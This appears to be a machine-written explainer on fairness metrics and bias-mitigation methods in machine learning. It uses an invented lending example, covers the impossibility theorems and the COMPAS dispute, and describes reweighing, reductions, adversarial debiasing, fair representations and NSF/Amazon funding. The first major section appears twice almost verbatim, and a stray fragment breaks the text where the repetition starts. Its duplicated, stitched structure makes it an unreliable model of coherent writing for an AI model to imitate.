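# Algorithms and interventions that reduce unfairness in machine learning

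## Deciding what the model should equalise

Machine learning models learn patterns from records of past cases and use them to make predictions about new ones. Banks, employers, hospitals and welfare offices use these predictions to decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or a visit from an investigator. A model can be right most of the time and still make more mistakes about some groups than about others. Fairness researchers measure these differences and look for ways to reduce them, work often called bias mitigation. They focus mostly on protected groups, whose members share a trait, such as sex or ethnicity, on which unequal treatment is a concern.

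Anyone who wants to shrink a difference first has to pick one, and there are several to pick from. An invented lender makes them easy to see. It has 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. In A, 300 would repay a loan, and in B, 100 would. The lender's model gives each applicant a risk score, here an estimate of the chance of repayment, and the lender approves everyone whose score reaches a cut-off, the threshold. That lets through 240 repayers and 90 defaulters in A, and 60 repayers and 30 defaulters in B. (A real lender never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. This one knows everything, for the sake of the arithmetic.)

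Five ratios describe the result. The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome the model predicts, here repayment. The selection rate is the share that receives the positive decision, here a loan. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of repayers who get a loan, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters who get one. Precision is the share of loan recipients who repay.

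| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 300/600 = 50% | 100/400 = 25% |
| Selection rate | 330/600 = 55% | 90/400 = 22.5% |
| True positive rate | 240/300 = 80% | 60/100 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 90/300 = 30% | 30/300 = 10% |
| Precision | 240/330 = 72.7% | 60/90 = 66.7% |
| Accuracy | 450/600 = 75% | 330/400 = 82.5% |

The model is right about 780 of the 1,000 applicants, an accuracy of 78%, but accuracy is a poor guide to fairness. The model is more accurate in B than in A, even though it turns away 40% of the people in B who would repay and only 20% of those in A. Most applicants in B would default, so refusing them is usually correct, and a lender that refused all of B would still be 75% accurate.

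### Three definitions and the case for each

Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups. The lender is far from it, because its 22.5% selection rate for one group is about two-fifths of the 55% rate for another. The 1978 US federal guidelines on hiring treated a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a sign of adverse impact.

The moral case for demographic parity is strongest when there is reason to distrust the base rates. B's members may default more because earlier lenders charged them more, or the records of who defaulted may be unreliable. Parity is also easier to check, because anyone can compute selection rates from the decisions alone, while the true positive rate depends on whether the 580 refused applicants would have repaid. However, parity can require lending to people who will default. If the lender kept its total of 420 loans and gave them to 42%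 of each group, 168 would go to B. Only 100 people in B would repay, so at least 68 of those loans would go to defaulters even if the lender could predict perfectly. Defaulting may leave a borrower worse off than being refused, so it is unclear whether parity would help B.

Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates. It rests on the idea that people who would repay have the same claim to a loan whatever group they belong to. The lender currently approves 80% of these people in A and 60% in B. A perfect model satisfies equal opportunity, so predicting better never counts against a lender under this definition. But a perfect model would still approve 50% of A and 25% of B, because those are the groups' repayment rates, and someone who thinks injustice produced that difference is unlikely to be satisfied with the result.

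Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. Under equal opportunity alone, a lender with a bad model of group B could comply by lowering B's threshold until it approved 80 repayers and, say, half of the 300 defaulters. Those 150 loans to defaulters would end in debt collection. The false positive rate matters even more when the positive decision is a burden, as with the model the city of Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation, where a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion.

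Others argue for equalising precision. If precision is equal, approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups, and loan officers have no grounds for treating an approved applicant from B as a worse risk. This lender's officers have some grounds, because precision is 72.7% for A and 66.7% for B.

All of these definitions concern gaps between groups, and a gap can be closed by helping the worse-off group or by harming the better-off one. The lender could reach equal opportunity by approving 20 more repayers in B, or by refusing 60 more in A, which would help nobody in B. Researchers call the second approach levelling down. A Harvard project under Yiling Chen and Ariel Procaccia has a related concern, according to its summary in Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon*: the usual fairness measures may conflict with the welfare of the groups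 they are meant to protect. The team proposes to judge systems by people's own preferences instead. This seems like a fair objection to making equality the only goal, but a weaker objection to measuring the gaps, since someone still has to notice that B's repayers are losing out.

### Why the definitions conflict

It would be convenient to demand everything at once. Some algebra shows why the lender can't.

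Take a group of *n* applicants with base rate *p*. There are *n·p* repayers, of whom the lender approves TPR·*n·p*, and *n*·(1−*p*) defaulters, of whom it approves FPR·*n*·(1−*p*). Precision is the approved repayers divided by everyone approved, and *n* cancels:

precision = TPR·*p* / (TPR·*p* + FPR·(1−*p*))

So precision depends on the base rate as well as on the two error rates. Suppose the lender achieves equalized odds, with a TPR of 2/3 and an FPR of 1/4 in both groups. In A it approves 200 repayers and 75 defaulters, for a precision of 72.7%. In B it approves about 67 repayers and the same 75 defaulters, for a precision of 47.1%. More than half of B's loans would end in default, even though both groups have the same error rates.

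The same formula in terms of odds makes the size of the problem clearer:

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) × (*p* / (1−*p*))

The odds of repayment are 1 to 1 in A and 1 to 3 in B, so equal precision requires the ratio of TPR to FPR to be three times as large in B. For example, if the model accepted 80% of repayers in both groups, and 30% of defaulters in A but 10% in B, precision would be 72.7% in both. The model would then satisfy equal opportunity and equal precision, but not equalized odds.

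Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. The selection rate is TPR·*p* + FPR·(1−*p*), so under equalized odds the gap in selection rates is (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates. With the numbers above, this is 5/12 × 25 percentage points, or about 10 points (45.8% against 35.4%). The gap disappears if TPR equals FPR, but then the model is useless because a repayer is no more likely to get a loan than a defaulter.

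There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the formulas are identical for both groups and all the measures can match. If the model predicts perfectly, TPR and precision are 100% and FPR is 0% in both groups, whatever their base rates. A lender that approves only repayers also has 100% precision, even if it misses other repayers. Perfect prediction does not produce demographic parity when base rates differ, as the 50% and 25% above show.

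Alexandra Chouldechova derived the relation between precision, base rate and error rates in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required scores to be calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. They also required the average score to be the same in every group for people who have the outcome, and the same in every group for people who lack it. These three conditions can all hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and they can all nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

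Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the higher-risk marks were about equally precise for both groups. Both claims were roughly correct. Because the two groups had different rates of rearrest, the score could hardly have had both equal precision and equal rates of wrong marks.

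I'd be wary of reading too much into these theorems.

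## Deciding what the model should equalise

Machine learning models learn patterns from past cases and use them to predict new ones. Banks, employers, hospitals and welfare offices rely on these predictions when deciding who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or a visit from an investigator. A model can be right most of the time and still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Fairness researchers measure these differences and try to reduce them. This work is often called bias mitigation. It focuses mostly on protected groups, which are groups of people who share a trait, such as sex or ethnicity, on which unequal treatment is a concern.

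Anyone who wants to shrink a difference first has to pick one, and there are several to pick from. An invented lender makes them easy to see. It has 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. In A, 300 would repay a loan, and in B, 100 would. The lender's model gives each applicant a risk score, here an estimate of the chance of repayment, and the lender approves everyone whose score reaches a cut-off, the threshold. That lets through 240 repayers and 90 defaulters in A, and 60 repayers and 30 defaulters in B. (A real lender never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. This one knows everything, for the sake of the arithmetic.)

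A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the outcome the model predicts, here repayment. Its selection rate is the share who receive the positive decision, here a loan. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of repayers who get a loan, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters who get one. Precision is the share of loan recipients who repay.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
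|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 300/600 = 50% | 100/400 = 25% |
| Selection rate | 330/600 = 55% | 90/400 = 22.5% |
| True positive rate | 240/300 = 80% | 60/100 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 90/300 = 30% | 30/300 = 10% |
| Precision | 240/330 = 72.7% | 60/90 = 66.7% |
| Accuracy | 450/600 = 75% | 330/400 = 82.5% |

Overall the model is right about 780 of the 1,000 applicants, an accuracy of 78%, but accuracy is a poor guide to fairness. The model is more accurate in B than in A, even though the lender turns away 40% of the people who would repay in B and 20% in A. Most applicants in B would default, so a lender that refused all of them would still be right 75% of the time.

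### Three definitions and the case for each

Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups. The lender's rates, 22.5% and 55%, are far from equal. The 1978 US federal guidelines on hiring treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a sign of adverse impact, and the lender's lower rate is about two-fifths of its higher one.

The moral case for demographic parity is strongest when there is reason to distrust the base rates. Perhaps B's members default more because earlier lenders charged them more, or perhaps the records of who defaulted are unreliable. Demographic parity is also easier to check, because anyone can compute selection rates from the decisions alone, while the true positive rate depends on what the 580 refused applicants would have done. But if the lender kept its total of 420 loans and gave them to 42% of each group, 168 would go to B.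 Only 100 people in B would repay, so at least 68 of those loans would go to defaulters even if the lender could predict perfectly. A default may leave the borrower worse off than a refusal, so it is far from clear that this helps B.

Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates. It is based on the idea that people who would repay have the same claim to a loan whatever group they belong to. The lender currently approves 80% of these people in A and 60% in B. A perfect model satisfies equal opportunity, so a lender never has to predict less accurately to meet it. But equal opportunity does not correct for differences in repayment rates between groups. A perfect model would approve 50% of A and 25% of B, which would do little to satisfy someone who thinks injustice caused the difference in repayment.

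Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only the latter, so a lender with a bad model of group B could satisfy it by lowering B's threshold until 80 repayers got through, along with, say, half of the 300 defaulters. Those 150 loans would end in debt collection. The false positive rate matters even more when the positive decision is a burden. In a model that selects welfare applications for investigation, like the one the city of Amsterdam built, a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion.

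Some people also defend equal precision, because it gives loan officers no grounds for treating an approved applicant from B as a worse risk than one from A. This lender's officers have some grounds for doing so, since precision is 72.7% for A and 66.7% for B.

All of these definitions concern gaps, which can be closed by helping one group or by harming the other. The lender could reach equal opportunity by approving 20 more repayers in B. It could also refuse 60 more repayers in A, which would help nobody in B; researchers call this levelling down. A Harvard project under Yiling Chen and Ariel Procaccia addresses a related problem. According to the project summary in Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon*, the usual fairness measures may conflict with the welfare of the groups they should protect, and the team looks to people's own preferences instead.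 This is a good objection to making equality the only goal, but a weaker one to measuring the gaps, because measurement is still needed to show that B's repayers are losing out.

### Why the definitions conflict

It would be convenient to demand everything at once. Some algebra shows why the lender can't.

Take a group of *n* applicants with base rate *p*. There are *n·p* repayers, of whom the lender approves TPR·*n·p*, and *n*·(1−*p*) defaulters, of whom it approves FPR·*n*·(1−*p*). Precision is the number of approved repayers divided by the number of people approved, and *n* cancels:

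precision = TPR·*p* / (TPR·*p* + FPR·(1−*p*))

So precision depends on the base rate as well as on the TPR and FPR. Suppose the lender achieves equalized odds, with a TPR of 2/3 and an FPR of 1/4 in both groups. It approves 200 repayers and 75 defaulters in A, for a precision of 72.7%. It approves about 67 repayers and 75 defaulters in B, for a precision of 47.1%. More than half of B's loans would end in default, even though repayers have the same chance of approval in both groups and so do defaulters.

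Rewriting the formula in terms of odds makes the size of the problem clearer:

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) × (*p* / (1−*p*))

The odds of repayment are 1 to 1 in A and 1 to 3 in B, so equal precision requires the ratio of TPR to FPR to be three times as large in B. For example, if the lender approved 80% of repayers in both groups, and 30% of defaulters in A but 10% in B, precision would be 72.7% in both. The lender would then satisfy equal opportunity and equal precision, but not equalized odds.

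Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds in much the same way when base rates differ. The selection rate is TPR·*p* + FPR·(1−*p*), so under equalized odds the gap in selection rates is (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates. With the numbers above, the gap is 5/12 of 25 percentage points, or about 10 points (45.8% against 35.4%). The gap disappears if TPR equals FPR, but then a repayer is no more likely to get a loan than a defaulter, so the model is useless.

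There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the formulas are identical for both groups and all the measures can match. If the model predicts perfectly, TPR is 1, FPR is 0, and precision is 100% whatever the base rates. A lender that approves some repayers and no defaulters also has 100% precision, even if it misses other repayers. Perfect prediction does not produce demographic parity when the base rates differ, as the 50% and 25% above show.

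Alexandra Chouldechova derived the relation between precision, base rates and error rates in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They wanted scores to be accurate as probabilities, so that in each group 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. They also wanted the average score to be the same in every group, both among people who have the outcome and among people who don't. Again, these conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

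Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the higher-risk label was about equally precise for both groups. Both sides were roughly right about the numbers. Because rates of rearrest differed between the groups, equal precision ruled out equal error rates.

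These theorems rule out only exact equality, and the conflict between measures is more serious the further apart the base rates are. If B's base rate were 45% rather than 25%, equalized odds at the same rates would put B's precision at 68.6%, about four points below A's, and many lenders could accept that gap. At 25%, somebody has to choose between the measures. The US National Science Foundation, which funded research on these methods together with Amazon, acknowledged in its last call for proposals that different measures can lead to different conclusions (NSF, 2021). It wanted policy makers, business leaders and the justice system, among others, to inform the choice.

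### Where the gaps come from

The same call lists data sampling, data selection, algorithm design and optimisation criteria as places where bias enters. Biases from sampling and optimisation tend to combine. Training usually minimises the total number of errors, so if the lender's records held 950 people from A and 50 from B, one point of accuracy in A would remove as many errors as 19 points in B. A model that fits A well and B badly then best meets the objective the lender set.

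Biased labels are a worse problem, because they also distort any audit of the model. A label is the recorded outcome from which the model learns. Suppose the lender's records wrongly list 20 of B's 100 repayers as defaulters, and the model reproduces the records perfectly. It will refuse those 20 people, so its true positive rate for B will be 80%, but an auditor who uses the same records will compute 100%. The problem is worse still if the label is a past loan officer's decision, because the model then learns which applicants the officer favoured. Of the three definitions, only demographic parity is unaffected by biased labels, because it does not use outcomes.

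Deleting the protected trait from the data doesn't solve the problem, because other features, called proxies, carry information about it. Suppose 320 of B's 400 applicants live in the north of the city, but only 60 of A's 600 do. Within each group, northerners and southerners repay equally often, so the district predicts repayment only through its link to the group. A model trained only on the district will still give northerners a 29% chance of repaying (110 of 380) and southerners a 47% chance (290 of 620). With a threshold of 40%, the lender refuses everyone in the north. It therefore approves 90% of A's repayers and 20% of B's without knowing anyone's group.

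Deletion narrowed the gap here, because a model with access to the group would have approved all of A and none of B. But the gap is still 70 points, and a lender that keeps no record of the trait can no longer compute it. Using a trait can also make predictions worse for some of the people it describes. One of the projects in the awards that NSF (2021) announced, on patient attributes in medicine, develops tools to find cases where this happens.

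### Where to intervene

Mitigation methods fall into three families by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by reweighing, which makes some past cases count for more than others. In-processing changes the training procedure, typically by adding a penalty for the gap between groups to the training objective, or by limiting that gap. Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and changes its outputs. The lender might set a separate threshold for each group, or use the equalized-odds correction, which adjusts decisions until both error rates are the same across groups.

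Access often determines which family of methods an organisation can use. A bank that buys its scores from a vendor can't retrain the model, but it can change its own thresholds. A fault can also be addressed at a different stage from the one where it arose, so a lender can partly offset a skewed sample by adjusting thresholds. None of the three families can repair a bad label unaided. If the records list 20 repayers as defaulters, a method that equalises true positive rates will equalise the wrong rates.

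### What NSF and Amazon asked for

NSF and Amazon started their Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence (FAI) in 2019. The topic list from NSF (2019) includes "mitigation strategies", alongside transparency, accountability and the validation of fairness. The 2021 list also includes "algorithmic advances" and "fairness objectives", so it covers both the methods and what they should aim at. Both calls invited proofs that certain fairness criteria are mutually inconsistent, like those of Chouldechova and Kleinberg.

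Applicants had to explain how they would embed their work in real systems and how they would evaluate it. In 2019, NSF returned proposals without review if either section was missing. Amazon paid part of the cost but had no role in selecting the winners.

According to Amazon Science, NSF made 21 awards in the first two rounds and 13 in the third, with the third round worth up to $9.5 million in total. Amounts for single projects can mislead because the budgets in NSF's award listing leave out Amazon's share, as NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains. Only some of the funded work was mitigation in the narrow sense. The third round includes Michigan State's work on fair data representations and Iowa's work on training methods that don't depend on one threshold, but also machine translation for patients and job applicants. NSF now lists the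 program as archived.

It is unclear whether any FAI award was among the grants that NSF terminated in 2025. NSF (2025) said it was ending awards that no longer matched its priorities, including work on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025) counted 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion on the list as of May 21. According to IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*, a computer scientist studying how AI tools could mitigate bias in medical information lost funding in April. That resembles the subject of an FAI award, but the article identifies neither the researcher nor the project, and it is not known whether NSF later restored the money. NSF had reinstated 114 awards by June 30, 2025, under a court order that covers University of California researchers. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks the disruptions,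 reported that as of May 2026 NSF had not updated its public list of terminations since June 2025, so the list is of limited help for anything later.

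## Changing the training data or the training procedure

A lender that trains its own model can reduce the gaps before the model makes any decisions. The simplest method changes how much weight each record gets in training without altering the records themselves.

### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, wanted to learn from records that past decision makers had biased, such as those of an employment bureau that had favoured white men for senior posts. Their reweighing method gives each training example this weight:

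weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of examples that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. In the lender's records, 60% of applicants belong to A and 40% of all applicants repay, so repayers from A would make up 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the records. They actually make up 30%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.24/0.30 = 0.8.

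| Group and label | People | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 300 | 24% | 30% | 0.8 | 240 |
| A, defaulted | 300 | 36% | 30% | 1.2 | 360 |
| B, repaid | 100 | 16% | 10% | 1.6 | 160 |
| B, defaulted | 300 | 24% | 30% | 0.8 | 240 |

After weighting, 240 of 600 in A and 160 of 400 in B count as repayers, which is 40% in both groups.

Training now minimises weighted errors. In B, refusing a repayer has a weight of 1.6, and accepting a defaulter has a weight of 0.8. If the model can use the group, approving someone in B with repayment chance *p* gives a lower expected error than refusing them when 1.6*p* exceeds 0.8(1−*p*), which happens when *p* is above one third. In A, the same calculation gives a threshold of 60%. Without weights, the threshold is 50% for everyone. Reweighing therefore acts rather like setting a separate threshold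 for each group, determined in advance by the data. If the model can't use the group directly, the effect depends on how closely the other features correlate with it.

Kamiran and Calders also tested a blunter method called massaging, which changes the labels themselves. The lender would relabel 60 of B's defaulters as repayers and 60 of A's repayers as defaulters, choosing those whom a preliminary model ranks closest to the borderline. This also gives 40% in both groups, and in their experiments it beat reweighing on the trade-off between accuracy and the gap in selection rates. But the lender might find it hard to defend training on 120 labels it had deliberately changed.

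### Why balanced data can still give unbalanced decisions

The weights remove the association between group and label across the whole dataset. But the model predicts from features, which can still differ between groups.

Suppose the lender's only feature is whether an applicant has a long credit history. In group A, 325 people have one, and 225 of them repay. Of the other 275 people in A, 75 repay. Nobody in group B has a long credit history. Reweighing changes the repayment rate from 69% to 60% for people with long histories and from 26% to 31% for everyone else. With a threshold of 50%, the lender approves the same people before and after reweighing, which is 54% of A and nobody in B.

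Experiments show less extreme versions of this. In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) applied reweighing to three standard datasets, which removed the gap in the training data each time, as the formula guarantees. One of the datasets records the incomes of US census respondents, and on it they trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. The gaps in the model's decisions were mostly smaller than without reweighing across a range of thresholds, but some differences in error rates remained.

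Reweighing is still a sensible first attempt, since it takes one training run and works with any learning algorithm that accepts weights. For algorithms that don't, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others in proportion to the weights. The city of Amsterdam chose reweighing for its welfare model.

### Searching for better weights

The lender could also try many sets of weights and keep the ones that work best. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best candidates so far. Each candidate was a list of weights between 0 and 2, one for every combination of protected traits and label, so the lender would need four weights. They started with 20 random lists, trained a model with each, scored each model on prediction and fairness, and ran the search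 for 50 generations.

They compared the evolved weights with ordinary reweighing and with equal weights on 11 datasets, two of them from depression screening after childbirth. Every method got 1,000 model evaluations on each of 20 splits of the data. For each method, they kept the models that no other model matched or beat on both scores, then measured the area those models covered on a plot of predictive performance against fairness. The area grows when the models get better or offer a wider choice of trade-offs.

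| Prediction measure | Fairness measure | Datasets where evolved weights beat both alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Demographic parity | 10 of 11 |
| Ranking quality (AUROC) | Demographic parity | 7 of 11 |
| Ranking quality (AUROC) | False negatives | 5 of 11 |
| Accuracy | False negatives | 2 of 11 |

The false-negative measure uses the group whose rate of missed positives differs most from the overall rate, after adjusting for how common positives are in each group. In a statistical test over all the datasets, ordinary reweighing did no better than equal weights on either fairness measure. But the comparison probably favours the evolved weights, because training 1,000 times with the same weights and different random seeds gives similar models, while using 1,000 different sets of weights gives more varied models that cover more area.

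The results also depend on the fairness measure. Saini and colleagues suspect that demographic parity is easier to improve because a model can do so without helping anyone. In their example, a model accepts neither of the two people in one group and three of the four in another. After reweighing, it accepts none from the first group and one from the second. The gap falls from 75 points to 25 and accuracy stays at four out of six, but two people lose a positive decision and nobody gains one, which is known as levelling down. A search that scores models only on the gap and accuracy will still rate the second model higher.

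### Putting a price on the gap

Trying weights at random is wasteful when the size and direction of the remaining gap already indicate which way to move them. The reductions method of Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, uses that information. It looks for the model with the fewest errors among those whose gaps stay within a permitted size, and it handles each limit by attaching a price λ to breaking it:

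total cost = error rate + Σ λ × (gap − permitted gap)

Training then goes in rounds:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way and measure its gaps.
2. Raise the price of every limit the model breaks.
3. Convert the prices into a cost for each possible decision on each training example, and retrain.
4. Repeat until neither new prices nor a new model would change the total cost by more than a chosen tolerance.

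For demographic parity, the third step adds a penalty for approvals in one group and a reward for approvals in the other, which must cancel out across the dataset. Since A has 60% of the applicants and B has 40%, a penalty of 0.2 in A goes with a reward of 0.3 in B. If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and the model can use the group, approval is the better choice when the chance of repayment is above 60% in A or above 35% in B. These cut-offs are close to the ones reweighing gave. Unlike reweighing, the reductions method then measures the gap again and adjusts the penalty and reward.

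The result is usually a mixture of the models from all the rounds, with one chosen at random for each applicant. The credit-history example shows why. With one yes-or-no feature, the lender has only four possible models. Approving only people with long histories decides correctly for 725 of the 1,000 applicants and has a gap of 54 points. Approving only people without long histories has an equally large gap in the other direction. Approving everyone or refusing everyone has no gap, and refusing everyone is the more accurate of the two, with 600 correct decisions.

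Now suppose the lender permits a gap of half the original size, about 27 points. The best single model that complies is to refuse everyone. The lender can do better by tossing a coin for each applicant to choose between that model and the one that approves long histories. The gap is then 27 points, and the lender is right about 662 people on average.

The mixture also does nothing for group B, because the lender meets the limit entirely by turning away half of the people it used to approve in group A. The method picks this mixture because it is the most accurate one allowed. Another objection is that two applicants with identical files can get different answers. To avoid this randomness, Agarwal and colleagues suggest training one model for each of a range of surcharges and choosing among them. This is easy with two groups, where demographic parity leaves one number to vary. With four groups,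 demographic parity leaves three numbers and equalized odds leaves six, which they think would take too much computation to search.

In tests on four datasets, the method generally matched or beat the alternatives. Reweighing gave efficient trade-offs between accuracy and fairness but often left a substantial gap. Most methods could shrink the gaps a lot with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger on Dutch census data.

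The method can't equalise precision, because precision is measured on the people the model approves, and that set changes with every retraining. The guarantee is also looser for small groups, because the sampling error in a group's rate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A group a quarter of the size has about twice the error. For equal opportunity in B, the error depends on the number of repayers in the group, which is 100.

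### Training against a second model

Adversarial debiasing applies the correction at each step of training. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train two models together in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*. The predictor estimates the outcome, here repayment. The adversary estimates the person's group from the predictor's output. If the adversary does better than chance, the output contains information about the group, and the training procedure adjusts the predictor to remove it.

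Each model has a loss, a number that is larger the worse its estimates are: L_P for the predictor and L_A for the adversary. A gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a loss rises as each of the predictor's internal parameters increases. Ordinary training subtracts a small multiple of ∇L_P from the parameters, which lowers the predictor's loss. Zhang and colleagues subtract a small multiple of this instead:

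∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

The first term improves the predictions. The second term, the projection, is the part of the first that lies along the adversary's gradient. Removing it leaves only changes that don't affect the adversary's loss, at least for small steps. The third term increases the adversary's loss, and α controls how strongly.

A two-parameter example shows why the projection is included. Let ∇L_P be (1, 2), ∇L_A be (1, 0) and α be 0.5. Without the projection, the expression is (0.5, 2). Subtracting it lowers the first parameter and therefore the adversary's loss, which makes the group easier to guess. With the projection, the expression is (−0.5, 2). Subtracting it raises the first parameter and therefore the adversary's loss, while the predictor's loss still falls because the second parameter decreases.

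Which fairness definition the method pursues depends on what the adversary receives. For demographic parity it gets only the prediction. In the lender example, 79% of approved applicants belong to A but only 47% of refused ones do, so the decision alone gives a good deal away. (In practice the adversary receives the score, because a yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient.)

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome. Repayment itself gives some information about the group, since 75% of repayers belong to A, and equalized odds requires only that the decision add no more. The lender's decisions do add more, because A's share is 80% among approved repayers and 60% among refused ones. If the true positive rates were equal, both figures would be 75%. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on people who have the positive outcome.

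The original experiment used logistic regression on the census income data to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000, with sex as the protected trait. Although the experiment is early and the model is simple, the detailed results are still instructive.

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
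| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The remaining differences between the sexes were not statistically significant, which is a success by the standard of equalized odds. But the model correctly identified only two more high-earning women in the test data than before, and 222 fewer high-earning men. If a positive prediction brought a loan, almost all of the narrowing of the gap in true positive rates would be levelling down.

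Zhang and colleagues also describe the method as "often touchy", with poor settings making training diverge quickly. At first their models often settled closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, and they had to increase α gradually while shrinking the training steps. They proved that a model satisfies the chosen fairness definition if a sufficiently strong adversary can't beat chance, but the proof applies only if training gets that far. Their proof about where training ends up also needs assumptions that they acknowledge most neural networks don't meet.

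Even a perfect adversary can detect unfairness only in its input. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that a model can favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that the two effects cancel in the predictions and can be found only by looking inside the model.

### Removing the group from the model's internal description

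A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a loan file, into a list of numbers, called a representation, and makes its prediction from that list. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) defines the goal of fair representation learning as a representation that keeps what the task needs but is statistically independent of the group. Any decision based only on such a representation satisfies demographic parity, so one team could produce it and others could build on it without further checks for demographic parity.

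The accuracy lost under demographic parity depends on how strongly the outcome is linked to the group. A group's error rate can't be lower than the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. Demographic parity requires the lender to use the same selection rate for both groups, but their base rates are 50% and 25%, so their error rates must add up to at least 25 percentage points. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that this kind of lower bound applies to every method of learning fair representations.

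Vishnu Boddeti's FAI project at Michigan State University, for which Amazon Science lists an award of $331,698, set out to measure how close real models come to the fairness–accuracy frontier, the highest accuracy attainable at each permitted gap. Its application was face recognition. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024), which credits an NSF award that appears to be this one, estimates two versions of the frontier. The first is the best that any model could do with the available data, and the second is the best that a model could do if it already knew everyone's true outcome and group. A lender whose model is below the first frontier can improve its training, but it needs better data to get past the first frontier and cannot get past the second.

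They then tested more than 1,000 existing image models and found most of them far from the first frontier. On one task, detecting high cheekbones in photographs of celebrities, age and sex were the protected traits. Even the most accurate models had gaps of more than 11 points in equal opportunity and more than 20 points in selection rates. This isn't surprising, because the models weren't trained to be fair on this task, but it means that the theoretical limit didn't cause their distance from the frontier. On another task, recognising sex across seven racial groups, there was almost no trade-off, and a few models trained on extra data got past the first frontier.

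The frontiers are estimates, and the procedure may miss the true optimum. If it does, the real limits are more generous than the estimated ones. But Dehdashtian and colleagues fitted the frontiers to all the available data without holding any back for testing, which could make the frontiers look too good.

They also compared several ways of learning fair representations. An adversarial method, in which the adversary's input is the representation rather than the prediction, could reach the full range of gaps, but its results varied the most between runs. The most stable method computed the representation directly with a formula but couldn't reach every trade-off.

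Some methods reach parity by removing much of the useful information from the labels. Oldfield and colleagues ran an older technique, learned fair representations, on German credit records, and it labelled all 1,000 applicants as good risks. This leaves no gap between groups, but a model can't learn to distinguish good risks from bad ones when every label is the same. On the COMPAS data, the technique cut the number of positive labels from 2,795 to 161.

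It is also harder than it looks to confirm that group information has been removed from a representation, because a flexible model may recover the group even when a simple linear model fails. Boddeti's *Towards a Science of Trustworthy AI* presents Obliviator, a 2025 method that aims to prevent both kinds of model from recovering the group. According to Boddeti, blocking the flexible models unavoidably makes the representation less useful, though the loss is smaller if the people removing the information know which task the representation must serve.

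### What each method requires

| Method | What the organisation must control | Training effort | Measures it can target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Training data | One run | Demographic parity |
| Evolved weights | Training data and repeated training | Thousands of runs | Any measure it can compute |
| Reductions | Repeated training with a cost for each example | One run per round | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds |
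| Adversarial debiasing | Training code of a model that learns by gradients | One longer run, plus runs to find stable settings | The same three |
| Fair representations | The model's internal layers | One run per trade-off, often of a large network | Demographic parity, with variants for the other two |

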